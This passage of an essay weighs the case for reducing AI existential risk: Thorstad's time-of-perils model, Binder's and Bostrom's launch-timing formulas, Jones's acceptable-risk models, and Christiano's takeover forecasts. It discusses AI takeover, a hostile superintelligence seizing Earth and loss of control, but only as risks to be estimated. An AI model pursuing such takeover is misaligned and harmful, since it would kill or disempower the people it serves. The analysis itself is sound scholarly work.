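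The hypothesis claims that risk is high now and that it will fall later, and evidence for the first claim doesn't automatically support the second. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, mostly because of new technology. But as Thorstad (2023) points out in *High risk, low reward*, future technology will probably be much more powerful than ours, so the same reasoning might lead us to expect more danger later.

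### Why the later centuries matter so much

Thorstad starts from a simple model that he credits to Ord. Let each century of human life have the same value, *v*, and let the chance of extinction in every century be *r*. Humanity survives one century with probability 1 − *r*, two with probability (1 − *r*)², and so on. Adding up the value of all the centuries we might live through gives an expected value of

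*v*(1 − *r*) / *r*.

If *r* is 20%, the future is worth only four centuries. If *r* is 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now suppose we can reduce this century's risk by a fraction *f*, without changing the risk in later centuries. For example, *f* = 10% would take the risk from 20% to 18%. The gain works out as follows:

- The chance of surviving this century rises by *f* × *r*.
- Surviving it secures this century's value plus the expected value of the rest, which is *v* + *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, or *v*/*r*.
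- Multiplying the two gives *f* × *r* × *v*/*r* = *f* × *v*.

A higher risk means there is more danger to remove, but also that the people we save will probably be lost in a later century. These two effects cancel out, so halving a risk of 20% does exactly as much good as halving a risk of 2%. Even removing this century's risk entirely would gain only one century's worth of value.

More generous assumptions don't add much to the value of reducing risk while the risk stays at 20%. If each century is better than the last, so that the tenth from now is worth ten times as much as this one, cutting this century's risk by a tenth gains half of *v*. If every century is instead worth the same, but the same effort somehow cuts the risk by a tenth in every future century too, the gain is five-ninths of *v*.

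The time of perils makes a much larger difference. Suppose that after this century the risk falls to a low level *q* and stays there. Surviving this century now secures *v*/*q* instead of *v*/*r*, so the gain becomes

*f* × *r* × *v*/*q*.

With *r* = 20% and *q* = 0.1%, this is 200 × *f* × *v*, or 200 times as much as before. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth gains 20 centuries' worth of value instead of a tenth of one. This century's risk no longer cancels out of the formula, so a higher risk makes reducing it more valuable, as most people would expect.

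We can put these figures into the calculation from *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, in which £1 billion reduces the chance of catastrophe by one in 100,000 and each century contains ten billion people. If the risk stays at 20% forever, surviving this century secures an expected 50 billion lives, and a £10,000 donation saves about 5. The best short-term charities save about 4 with the same amount, so the two kinds of giving are nearly equally effective. If the risk falls to 0.1% after this century, the £10,000 donation saves about 1,000 lives.

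The dangerous period also has to be short. If it lasts *N* centuries, the gain is roughly *f* × *r* × *v*/*q* multiplied by (1 − *r*)ᴺ⁻¹, the chance of surviving the other dangerous centuries. The table shows the value, in centuries of human life, of cutting this century's risk by a tenth. It uses Thorstad's full formula, with a risk of 20% in each dangerous century.

| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 1 century | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
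|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 20 | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 200 | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

Thorstad explains the pattern with an example. If you had a 20% chance of dying each day this weekend and could then expect a long and happy life, it would make sense to spend a lot on getting through the weekend. If you faced the same chance every day for a year, you would almost certainly die whatever you did, and you would do better to make your remaining time as happy as possible.

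### What could make the later risk so low

For the risk per century to fall from 20% to 0.1%, something has to make the world 200 times safer and keep it that way. One suggestion is that humanity will become wiser and better at cooperating, but Thorstad finds this too vague to support such a large drop. For example, a country with 5% of the world's population has reason to care about 5% of the people a catastrophe would kill. If all countries acted as one, they would care about 20 times as many people, which is still far less than a 200-fold change. This comparison is rough, because caring 20 times as much about a danger could reduce it by more or less than a factor of 20. But those who expect growing wisdom to end the danger haven't explained how it would.

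Settling other planets would protect us from asteroids and supervolcanoes, since such disasters are very unlikely to happen on two planets in quick succession. However, Ord puts the total natural risk over the next century at only one in 10,000. Most of the one-in-six existential risk he estimates for the century comes from human activity, and a few colonists on Mars would have little protection against a hostile superintelligence that had already taken over Earth. The distances between stars might protect us better, but people won't live around other stars for many millennia, and at a 20% risk per century we would almost certainly not survive that long.

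The remaining possibility is that AI itself ends the dangerous period. A superintelligent system that did what people wanted might detect engineered viruses early, help governments avoid wars and stop anyone from building a hostile AI. Thorstad mentions this argument in a footnote but sets it aside as too complicated for one paper. He therefore concludes that the time of perils is poorly supported without assessing what may be the best argument for it.

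That argument depends on several premises. *Charting the precipice* lists some of them, including that existential risk is high now and that well-behaved AI would be capable enough to deal with the other dangers. It calls all of its premises controversial to some degree and says it is reasonable to give the combination a low probability. The AI would also have to keep the world safe permanently, because suppressing a danger for a century or two adds only a century or two of value.

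Advanced AI could also be a lasting source of danger. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, warn that superintelligence could discover a cheap, easily built weapon capable of destroying humanity. Preventing anyone from building it might take extreme forms of surveillance and international agreement for as long as the knowledge existed. They suggest that a single actor powerful enough to stabilise the world may help in such an emergency. But that actor could do great harm itself, and its rule might be very hard to undo.

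People will also build advanced AI more than once, and each more capable generation could bring a new transition. If one arrived every five years, each with a 2% chance of catastrophe, the total risk over a century would be about 33%, and the danger would continue into the next century like any state risk. If each generation instead helped make the next one safer, halving the chance each time, the total would stay below 4% however many generations followed. Whether AI is a transition risk therefore depends largely on whether safe systems make their successors safe.

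### How confident a longtermist needs to be

Nobody knows whether the danger will pass, but a longtermist doesn't need to be sure that it will. Let *p* be the probability that the risk falls to *q* after this century, and suppose that otherwise it stays at *r*. The expected gain from cutting this century's risk by *f* is then

*f* × *v* × (*p* × *r*/*q* + 1 − *p*).

With *r* = 20% and *q* = 0.1% again, a 5% chance that the danger passes makes the work about 11 times as valuable as it would be if the risk were certain to stay high. *Extinction risk and longtermism* argues similarly that a 5% or 10% chance of something ensuring our long-term survival is enough. Asked in the comments why the figure shouldn't be 0.5%, the author replied only that this felt too low. At 0.5%, the work is about twice as valuable as under constant risk.

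Uncertainty about the size of a constant risk has a similar effect. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks the Stern Review's 0.1% a year is at least ten times too high. If 0.1% and 0.01% seem equally plausible, the chance of surviving 10,000 years is about 18%, almost entirely because the lower figure might be right. Averaging the two rates first would give a misleading 0.4%.

Thorstad's argument is therefore very effective against anyone confident that existential risk will stay high, but much less effective against someone who is unsure. It still shows how heavily the longtermist case depends on a forecast about later centuries. Greaves and MacAskill's smallest estimate of the future population gives humanity a 0.1% chance of lasting ten million centuries. If the risk were constant, it would have to be less than one in a million per century to allow that chance. So anyone who accepts both their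 estimate and Ord's one in six must think the danger might pass.

### When waiting makes a transition safer

If advanced AI is a transition risk, delaying it could give researchers time to make it safer. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated that for every second we put off settling our local group of galaxies, at least ten trillion people who could have lived there never will. He still concluded that reducing existential risk matters more than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years. One percent of a billion years is ten million years, so reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

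This applies to someone who wants as many good lives as possible. Bostrom noted that people who take a person-affecting view have more reason to hurry, because a long delay would outlast everyone alive today. His comparison also counts only the time lost, but waiting may bring its own dangers. If nuclear war and other threats carry a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, ten years of waiting cancels the whole percentage point of risk reduction.

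A simple model by Binder (2021), which Bostrom (2026) summarises in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, weighs these two dangers against each other. The chance that humanity survives both the wait and the launch is the chance that nothing else destroys it first, multiplied by the chance that the launch goes well. It is worth waiting as long as the second chance is growing faster, in proportional terms, than the first is shrinking. If the background danger is *h* per year and safety research reduces the launch risk by a steady proportion *k* per year, the best time to launch is when the launch risk has fallen to

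*h* / (*h* + *k*).

Suppose a launch today would carry a 20% risk, and research lowers that risk by about 10% a year. With a background danger of 0.1% a year, the best wait is about 30 years, by which time the launch risk is down to 1%. Humanity's overall chance of survival is then 96%, compared with 80% if we launch today. With a background danger of 1% a year, the best wait is only about eight years, and the overall chance rises just to 84%. If research reduced the launch risk by only 1% a year with that same 1% background danger, waiting would lower the chance of survival.

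People may also disagree about which background danger to use. A government that fears its own destruction in a war has a higher *h* than humanity as a whole, because its enemies could destroy it without killing everyone. In the example, a government with an *h* of 1% would launch at a risk of 9%, although launching at a risk of 1% would be better for humanity.

### Faster growth and cumulative risk

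Economists have asked more broadly whether faster technological progress makes catastrophe more or less likely. Aschenbrenner (2020), in *Existential risk and growth*, modelled a society that divides its workers and researchers between consumer goods and safety. The risk of catastrophe is proportional to *C*ᵉ/*H*ᵇ, where *C* is the output of consumer goods, *H* is the output of safety, and the exponents describe how strongly each affects the risk. As people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose by dying, so they put more resources into safety. Under a range of assumptions, the risk rises at first and later falls towards zero. Faster growth then makes the world more dangerous for a while but brings the safer period forward.

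Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for a time of perils but has several objections. In the model the danger comes from consumption, while those who expect an AI catastrophe think it will come from technology. Safety research can also be dangerous. Ord opposes research into deflecting asteroids, for example, because someone could use the same technology to steer one towards Earth. And the favourable result assumes that society divides its resources in the best possible way, but each country gains only part of the benefit of its own safety spending, so countries tend to leave the work to others.

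A later version, *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024), adds a simpler reason why speed may help, which is that society spends less time at each level of technology. If a society spends 100 years at a level where the risk is 0.1% a year, the total risk is about 10%. If it moves through in 50 years, the total is about 5%. A society that stopped at that level would face the same risk every year until a catastrophe happened. According to the abstract of the December 2025 version, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), the growth rate that minimises risk is "typically positive and may easily be high".

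This reasoning works best for state risks. In a passage from their paper quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that if faster growth only brings dangerous experiments forward, the cumulative transition risk stays the same. It goes up if doing experiments faster makes each one more dangerous. Suppose the risk in any year rises with the square of the number of experiments. Ten experiments at one a year then create 10 units of risk in total, while the same ten at two a year create 4 units in each of five years, or 20 in total. In that case the safest growth rate is finite, but it stays above zero as long as there is any state risk.

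These results do not support building advanced AI as fast as possible. Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe an acceleration that affects all technologies equally, including those that make us safer. A race to build more capable AI speeds up one dangerous technology and may leave less time to test it, so it fits the example with the squared risk better.

### How much risk the benefits could justify

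Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how large a risk of extinction people should accept for the prosperity AI might bring. In his first model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Americans currently value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times average annual consumption. In the model, continuing to use AI is worth the risk until people are so rich that they value a year of life at ten times their annual consumption, because ten is the ratio of the 10% gain to the 1% risk.

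The answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, society should use the AI for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction in return for becoming 55 times richer. If the benefits of extra consumption shrink faster, as many economists assume, society should stop after four and a half years, with a 4% chance of extinction and consumption up by 57%. If the risk is 2% a year instead of 1%, society shouldn't use the AI at all. Jones says he made up the 1% and 2% figures.

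His second model treats AI as purely a transition risk, with a single chance of extinction at the start. If the benefit of extra consumption falls quickly as people get richer, society should accept a risk of up to about 5% for growth of 10% a year, and even unlimited wealth would justify only about 7%. But if AI also halved the death rate, so that people lived for 200 years on average instead of 100, the acceptable risk would rise to 29%. Longer lives raise it so much because the gain, like the loss from extinction, is in years of life.

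Jones finds that giving more weight to future generations can either lower or raise the acceptable risk. If AI brings only wealth, the acceptable risk falls towards zero, because there is more to lose. If AI also lengthens life, the acceptable risk can rise, because future generations would live longer too. In one simple example, doubling everyone's lifespan would justify a 50% chance of extinction.

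These figures come from comparing AI now with no AI, and Jones acknowledges that it may be better to wait until the risk is lower. Houlden's 2024 extension of *The AI Dilemma* adds the option of a pause. After Houlden corrected an error in the code in August 2025, pausing was the best choice in some cases. Binder's model and Jones's second model also assume that a successful launch ends the danger from AI. They can help us decide how to handle a transition, but they are not evidence that the danger will pass.

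### What "temporary" implies

If two dangers each pose a 20% risk this century, the one that will soon end can be worth 200 times as much effort as the one that will continue. There is also less time to act on it. Telangana's officials could still repair Samagra Vedika in ten years, although the families would have gone hungry in the meantime. But AI safety work that starts after the transition comes too late to make the transition safer.

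If the danger is lasting, present harms look more pressing by comparison. Thorstad notes that when existential risk is high and lasting, even people who care only about doing the most good may do more good by spending their money on people alive today.

Even on this argument, the danger from AI matters partly for its own sake. If the risk stays at 20%, £10,000 saves one life in this century and four in later ones. If the risk falls to 0.1%, it saves one in this century and 999 in later ones. The final value, *F*, is 1 in both cases, and only the value through the far future, *I*, changes. A longtermist who expects the danger to pass will therefore say that preventing an AI catastrophe matters mainly for the sake of the far future, but only because so many people could live afterwards. If we knew that an asteroid would destroy Earth in 2127 whatever anyone did, the danger from AI would be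 just as temporary, but all of its importance would come from what it could do to people living before then.

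## Reasons to fear catastrophe that do not depend on future generations

An AI catastrophe could kill people who are already alive, which is a reason to fear it that requires no theory about distant generations. Alexander (2022), in *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*, made this point to effective altruists, people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. They had begun introducing AI safety to newcomers by asking whether someone born in the year 30,000 matters as much as someone alive today. Alexander thought it would be more persuasive to tell anyone under about 50 that AI might kill them and everyone they know.

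He cited a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who gave a 10% chance that AI would transform the world by 2031 and a 50% chance that it would by 2052. We can turn a forecast like this into a personal risk. A British man of 23 has roughly a 5% chance of dying from ordinary causes in the next 30 years. If there is a 50% chance that such AI arrives in that time, and an 8% chance that it then kills everyone, AI adds about 4 percentage points to his risk. AI would then be more likely to cause his early death than any single disease or kind of accident.

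The comparison can mislead, because dying young is unlikely. A man who dies at 30 is more likely to have been killed by a bus than by Alzheimer's disease, but that doesn't make buses the greater threat over a lifetime. A 4% chance of death is still far more than most people would knowingly accept.

### A takeover within three years

Cotra's forecast left time for a young person to reach middle age, but Paul Christiano warned in Toronto of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. According to the transcript from Christiano and Wiblin, he saw meaningful risk even in the next six to twelve months, and he thought an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room.

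Paul Christiano used to expect slower progress. *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover* (Patel, 2023) described his timelines for advanced AI as relatively modest, with a 15% chance by 2030 and 40% by 2040. In September 2026 he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). The earlier figures were for the technology arriving and the later ones are for a disaster, so his view has changed more than it would appear from the numbers alone.

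Part of his evidence is how quickly AI has improved. A year ago, AI systems could complete fewer than 2% of a set of ten-hour freelance jobs to an acceptable standard, and he said the figure is now about 40%. He also said that AI brought more advances in mathematics in October 2026 than in the previous decade. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he thinks machine learning, the field that produces AI, could see similar gains, although it is messier and depends more on scarce computing power. He now gives about a two-thirds chance that AI research will speed itself up in a sustained way, up from a half two months earlier, but he has low confidence in the data. He stressed that nobody has a quantitative model of a takeover, or a set of past cases from which to calculate its probability.

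Even his September figure is alarming for ordinary reasons. If half of such disasters killed everyone, each of us would have a 7.5% chance of dying in one by late 2029. Almost everyone at risk has already been born, so someone who cares only about people alive today would have no reason to call this danger "long-term".

### £12,500 for each life

How this reason compares with others depends on what it costs to reduce the risk. The calculation from Greaves and colleagues assumed that £1 billion would reduce the chance of an AI catastrophe by 0.001%, and multiplied this by 100 trillion future people. If we count only the 8 billion people alive now, and assume that the catastrophe would kill them all, the result is very different:

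- 0.001% of 8 billion is 80,000, so the £1 billion saves 80,000 lives in expectation.
- That is £12,500 for each life.
- The best charities save about 4 lives for £10,000, or one for each £2,500.

AI safety does 2,500 times as much good as the charities if we count future people, but only a fifth as much if we don't. An AI catastrophe still matters for reasons besides the far future, because the 80,000 people still count when we leave out everyone who might come later. But a donor who counts only the living would do more good by giving to the charities.

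The cost per person saved also depends on when the catastrophe would happen. The median person today is a little over 30, so more than half of the people now alive will have died by 2076. Preventing a catastrophe that year would cost more than £25,000 for each of them still living. The increase would be smaller if we also counted children who will be born anyway. Forecasts of an early catastrophe therefore strengthen the case based on people alive today, because nearly all of them would still be alive in, say, 2029.

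Alexander recognised that people who count only the living could disagree with longtermists in principle. Suppose the choice is between lifting a billion people out of poverty for certain and having a 1% chance of preventing a war that would kill 10 billion. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, the two options are equally good for the living, but a longtermist would much prefer to prevent the war. Alexander doubted that such choices come up much in practice. A one-in-a-million chance of preventing the apocalypse saves 7,000 living people in expectation. Good charities could save that many for about $30 million, and he expected the same money to reduce existential risk by much more than one in a million. Greaves and colleagues' guess implies that it would reduce the risk by less than a third of one in a million.

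Lifland (2022), in *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, tested Alexander's claim by comparing several causes. For AI, he used an estimate by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that an extra $100 million a year could reduce the risk by 1%. He assumed 30 years of spending and an initial risk of 10%, so $3 billion would lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points. That would save 8 million of the people now alive, at $375 each.

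| Use of the money | Dollars per life saved, counting only current lives |
|---|---|
| Preventing an AI catastrophe | 375 |
| Animal welfare (for the equivalent of one human life) | 450 |
| Preventing a biological catastrophe | 1,000 |
| Preventing nuclear war | 1,250 |
| Bednets and similar health programmes | 4,500 |

On these figures, AI safety is twelve times as cost-effective as bednets. But Lifland's guess about what a billion can achieve is about 33 times as optimistic as the one behind the £12,500, and neither has much evidence behind it. His figure for biological catastrophes shows how uncertain the estimates are. He replaced a published estimate that implied a cost of $104,167 per life with $1,000, partly because the published estimate was presented as conservative. Further spending would probably also achieve less, because the first donors can fund the most promising projects.

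Lifland therefore treats all these causes as roughly equal for people alive today. He concludes that anyone who ranks existential risk well above the others may have to care about future people. AI safety does better than bednets on either guess if 100 trillion future people count. If only the 8 billion people alive today count, £1 billion spent on AI safety has to reduce the risk by at least one in 20,000 to match the charities, and nobody knows whether it can.

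### What governments already pay

Rich countries spend far more than £12,500 to save a life. Jones used a figure of $250,000 for a year of an American's life, which implies about $10 million for someone with 40 years left. US agencies use similar values to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost.

Suppose a government counts only the lives of its own citizens. The £1 billion would save about 3,400 of 340 million Americans in expectation, at about £300,000 each, which is still a bargain for the United States. A country of 7 million people would save 70 of its citizens at more than £14 million each, so it would need other countries to share the cost.

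Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, base their case on cost-benefit analysis, the ordinary method that governments use for such decisions. They start from Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years, which are 10% for an AI catastrophe, 3% for an engineered pandemic and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. They then work out the risk to each American:

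- The chance that at least one of these disasters happens within the century is about 17%.
- If the risk is the same in every decade, that is 1.85% per decade.
- They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, out of a population of up to 9 billion. Each person's risk of dying in one is therefore at least five-ninths of 1.85%, or about 1.03%.
- Some Americans will die of other causes first, which leaves about 1% per decade. That is roughly ten times their risk of dying in a car accident.

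A programme that removed a tenth of this risk for a decade would save 340,000 American lives in expectation. At $10 million per life, that would be worth $3.4 trillion, even if we gave no weight to foreigners or future generations.

Shulman and Thornley prefer this argument because they think the longtermist one "overshoots". If the loss of all future generations would be overwhelmingly bad, a government should demand extreme sacrifices from its citizens for even a minuscule reduction in existential risk. Most voters don't care enough about whether future generations exist for a democratic government to adopt such a policy. Shulman and Thornley claim that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as that policy would. This can be true only if most effective measures are cheap enough to pass a cost-benefit test.

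Ord thinks they concede too much. He says many moral views make it especially bad for one generation to destroy humanity, and that the reasons can concern the past as well as the future. For example, we might owe it to earlier generations not to throw away what they handed down to us.

Lifland's argument is compatible with Shulman and Thornley's because the two compare AI safety with different things. Lifland compares it with the best use a donor could find for the money anywhere in the world, while Shulman and Thornley compare it with what a rich country already pays to protect its own people. A price of £12,500 per life is therefore too high for the donor, even though it is far below what the government already pays.

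### Catastrophes that leave survivors

The argument from the interests of people alive today is strongest for extinction. In other existential catastrophes everyone may survive, and people alive today may lose little even if humanity loses its long-term potential. If AI permanently fixed today's values and institutions, and life stayed about as good as it is now, most of us would hardly be worse off. A longtermist would still consider it a disaster, because life could have become so much better. William MacAskill wrote in a comment on Alexander's post that he thinks a large share of the future's expected value is lost this way, when people solve the technical problem of controlling AI but use AI to lock in poor values.

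People alive today still have reasons to fear some of these outcomes. Christiano thinks a takeover would end human self-determination even if nobody died (Christiano and Wiblin). A permanent tyranny would also harm its subjects from the first day. But for the people alive at the start, a tyranny that lasts a million years is hardly worse than one that lasts a hundred, so its permanence makes it much worse only if later people count.

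Leaving out future people also changes how disasters compare. A war that killed 5 billion of the 8 billion people alive now would be five-eighths as bad as extinction for the present generation. To a longtermist it might be only a tiny fraction as bad, provided the survivors could rebuild. This affects what governments should fund, such as Shulman and Thornley's example of refuges to help civilisation recover after a catastrophe. Refuges would do little for most people alive today, so cost-benefit analysis gives little reason to build them. Shulman and Thornley think governments should spend only as much on them as citizens are willing to pay out of concern for the long-term future.

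### Living long enough to benefit

MacAskill also warned in his comment that people who cared about AI only for the sake of the present generation might realise how much a safe superintelligence could do for them, decide that the danger was worth it, and start pushing for faster progress. Four years later, Bostrom calculated how much risk such people should accept.

In his 2026 paper on when to launch superintelligence, Bostrom considers only people who already exist. About 170,000 of them die every day, and he expects superintelligence to find cures for disease and ageing. He compares building it to a risky operation for a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease, whereas opponents often compare it to Russian roulette.

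He starts with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. The average person has about 40 years left to live. If medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, people would live for another 1,400 years on average. Let *x* be the chance that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching then increases life expectancy if

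(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97%.

The result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence raised average remaining life only from 40 years to 60, the highest acceptable risk on this measure would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. If life also became twice as good, it would rise to 67%.

There is also the option of waiting while researchers make the launch safer. This costs lives, because an average of 40 remaining years corresponds to a 2.5% chance of dying each year. Let *m*₀ be the death rate before the launch, *m*₁ the death rate after a successful one, and *r* the rate at which research reduces the launch risk. In Bostrom's basic timing model, life expectancy is highest if the launch happens when the risk has fallen to

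(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*).

If the risk is already below that level, waiting only lowers life expectancy. The table shows what the formula gives for several starting risks.

| Yearly fall in the launch risk | Launch when the risk reaches | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 31 years |
| 5% | 32% | none | 9 years | 21 years |
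| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9 years | 15 years |
| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 4 years | 5 years |

A long wait makes most sense when the starting risk is very high and safety research makes slow but useful progress. If research is fast, the wait can be short, and if it is very slow, people die during the wait for little gain in safety.

In these figures, a year of life in the distant future counts as much as next year. If people discount later years by 3% a year, the centuries they stand to gain are worth less to them now, so they should be more cautious. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the wait grows from 8 months to about two and a half years. But if life after the launch would be much better than life today, discounting can shorten the wait, because impatient people want the better life sooner. Few people would toss a coin between doubling their remaining life and dying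 immediately. When Bostrom allows for this, the waits get somewhat longer, but most stay modest.

He expects safety research to go fastest just after the first system capable of superintelligence exists, because researchers can then study that system directly. In his more detailed models, the best strategy is therefore often to reach that point quickly and then pause for a few months or years before releasing the system widely, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

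People who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so Bostrom thinks they should generally want an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable. By this reasoning Bismillah Bee, a poor and elderly widow, has more to gain from an earlier launch than a healthy student. But Bostrom assumes in his model that everyone who survives the launch gets the new treatments. That may not be true for Bee, who couldn't get subsidised rice from her own state.

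Bostrom says his models don't support any particular policy on their own, but they make him wary of pauses, which he thinks could push AI development into secret military programmes, require a totalitarian system of enforcement, or turn into a permanent ban. He also says that if researchers found an effective treatment for ageing without superintelligence, it could make sense to wait much longer.

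### Objections to the calculation

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström accuses Bostrom of giving himself deniability, because he can publish figures that favour haste and then answer any objection by saying that he was only exploring an assumption. In an online discussion of the paper, Bostrom said that he wouldn't argue that the person-affecting stance is correct, or endorse it all things considered. He thinks it may be part of a more complex view, and that governments come closer to serving their living citizens than to serving everyone who might ever exist. He also noted that his earlier papers, such as *Astronomical Waste*, explored the opposite assumption.

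Bostrom has a harder time answering the objection that living people want more than long and pleasant lives. Many of them want their children to outlive them and humanity to continue. Bostrom does consider people's concern for their families. A grandmother may prefer a later launch for the sake of her grandchildren, but the grandchildren may prefer an earlier one for hers, and he thinks these wishes roughly cancel out. But this argument covers only relatives who are already alive. Häggström says he cares about future generations too. A living person holds this wish, even though it concerns people who don't exist yet, so a calculation on behalf of the living should include it.

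Even a modest concern for later generations makes a large difference to how long people could wait before launching AI. With a starting risk of 50% that falls by 5% a year, the best launch date is nine years away and gives people an average of 774 more years of life. If they would give up a tenth of those years for later generations, they could wait about 22 years, which would reduce the launch risk from 32% to 16%.

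Häggström also objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent. He thinks most people wouldn't accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for a 1,000-year life. In his view, nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom's surgery analogy strengthens this objection, because surgeons need their patients' consent to operate.

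Other critics focused on a footnote in which Bostrom says that the risk could also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. Killing 97% of people so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years would give an average of 42 years each, slightly more than the 40 we have now. Judged by life expectancy alone, this is exactly as good as a launch with a 97% chance of killing everyone, yet almost anyone would call it an atrocity. People who care at all about later generations would consider the launch even worse, because a failed launch would leave nobody to have children, while the surviving 3% still could.

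Bostrom replied that the 97% figure shows only when a launch would increase life expectancy, not how much risk is acceptable. He added that there may be a moral difference between killing people and allowing a technology to go ahead, and that the killing would leave some people with vastly longer lives than others. These are fair reasons to judge the two cases differently. But they also mean that a launch isn't justified just by an increase in life expectancy, which is all the simple formula measures.

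### The same danger, different advice on speed

Binder's model, which maximises humanity's chance of survival, produces very different results from Bostrom's. If the launch risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait in Binder's model is about 30 years, when the risk is down to 1%. With the same figures, people who want to live as long as possible should wait less than a year and accept a risk of about 19%.

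The two models use almost the same formula. Binder weighs safety progress against humanity's annual chance of extinction, which is 0.1% in this example. Bostrom weighs it against an average person's annual chance of death, which he sets at 2.5%. Humanity would very probably survive a 30-year wait, but almost 2 billion people would die in that time at today's rate of 170,000 deaths a day.

However, leaving out future people doesn't by itself favour haste. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, it would be best to wait about 11 years in this example. If it neither lengthened nor improved life, the living would have no reason to accept any risk from launching it. The advice changes so sharply only for people who also expect superintelligence to give them centuries of extra life. They have as much reason as anyone to fear an AI catastrophe and could support the same safety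 research as a longtermist, but they would oppose a 30-year moratorium.

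## How present harms could raise the chance of catastrophe

Some of AI's present harms could make a catastrophe more likely. If surveillance helps a dictator stay in power forever, or false news weakens the response to a deadly pandemic, then reducing a present harm also reduces a long-term risk. Greaves and MacAskill treat bednets and AI safety as rival uses of the same money and leave out any effect bednets might have on the far future, so their comparison doesn't apply as easily to these harms.

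Toby Ord uses the term existential risk factor for a condition that makes an existential catastrophe more likely or harder to prevent, without being one itself. A common example is a war between great powers, which might lead them to use nuclear weapons or invent something worse. The EA Forum's entry on the term also defines the opposite, an existential security factor, which makes a catastrophe less likely.

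### Ord's measure of a risk factor

Ord measures a risk factor by how much the total chance of an existential catastrophe would fall if we could reduce the factor from its present level to its lowest. If *X* is an existential catastrophe and *f* is the level of the factor, the measure is

P(*X*, given *f* at its present level) − P(*X*, given *f* at its lowest).

As an invented example, suppose the factor is public distrust of government, and the chance of an existential catastrophe this century is 8% if distrust falls as low as it can go, 9% if it stays at today's level, and 12% if it rises as high as it can go. The measure is 9% minus 8%, or 1 percentage point, which is the risk we could remove by restoring trust. Letting trust collapse would add 3 points to today's risk, which Ord counts separately as the factor's potential.

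The measure uses the same units as the risk from a direct threat, so we can compare the two. In the example, restoring trust would reduce the total risk by one percentage point. That is 100 times the reduction from eliminating every natural danger, if we accept Ord's figure of one in 10,000 for those. If AI caused a tenth of that percentage point, it would add one in 1,000 to the chance of catastrophe. If the catastrophe were extinction, that would mean 8 million expected deaths among people alive today.

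We can't add up the measures of different factors, because they may overlap. Suppose there is a 2% chance of a catastrophic war that would start only if both distrust and rivalry between states were high. Removing either factor would prevent the war, so each has a measure of 2 percentage points, but the total risk is 2 points, not 4. The measure must also count only the risk that the factor causes. If an economic depression produced both the distrust and the danger of war, restoring trust might leave the danger unchanged.

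No one has reliable figures to put into the formula. *A Critique of The Precipice* approves of Ord's distinction between direct risks and risk factors, but objects that his probabilities rest on intuition, general knowledge and expert opinion. It says there is no evidence that forecasts are useful more than about five years ahead. Unreliable probabilities are a bigger problem for risk factors than for direct risks, because the measure needs two of them, and the difference between the two may be smaller than the error in either.

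### From today's AI to known dangers

Few people have described in detail how a present harm might lead to a catastrophe, as Chin (2025) points out in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) made an earlier attempt in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*. They start from near-term AI in Baum's sense and trace its effects to dangers that Ord and others had already identified, through steps that don't require human-level AI.

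Several of their pathways begin with relations between states. The United States and China both see leadership in AI as a source of national power. Fear of falling behind could lead them to neglect safety, invest in autonomous weapons and stop cooperating on other problems. If the rivalry became military, one of them might strike first with nuclear weapons, and a nuclear winter could then cause famine around the world. Rivalry could also tempt states to develop biological weapons. The treaty that bans such weapons had an annual budget of only $1.4 million, which Ord notes is less than that of an average McDonald's restaurant. If this neglect of safety lasted until someone built human-level AI, that AI would be more dangerous too.

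AI also affects the balance of power between states and companies. In the year to April 2021, Google's parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of $183 billion. When Australia proposed making online platforms pay for news that year, Facebook restricted Australian news outlets and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from the country. A government that struggles to regulate such companies, or gives in to their lobbying, may also respond slowly or weakly to existential risks of any kind.

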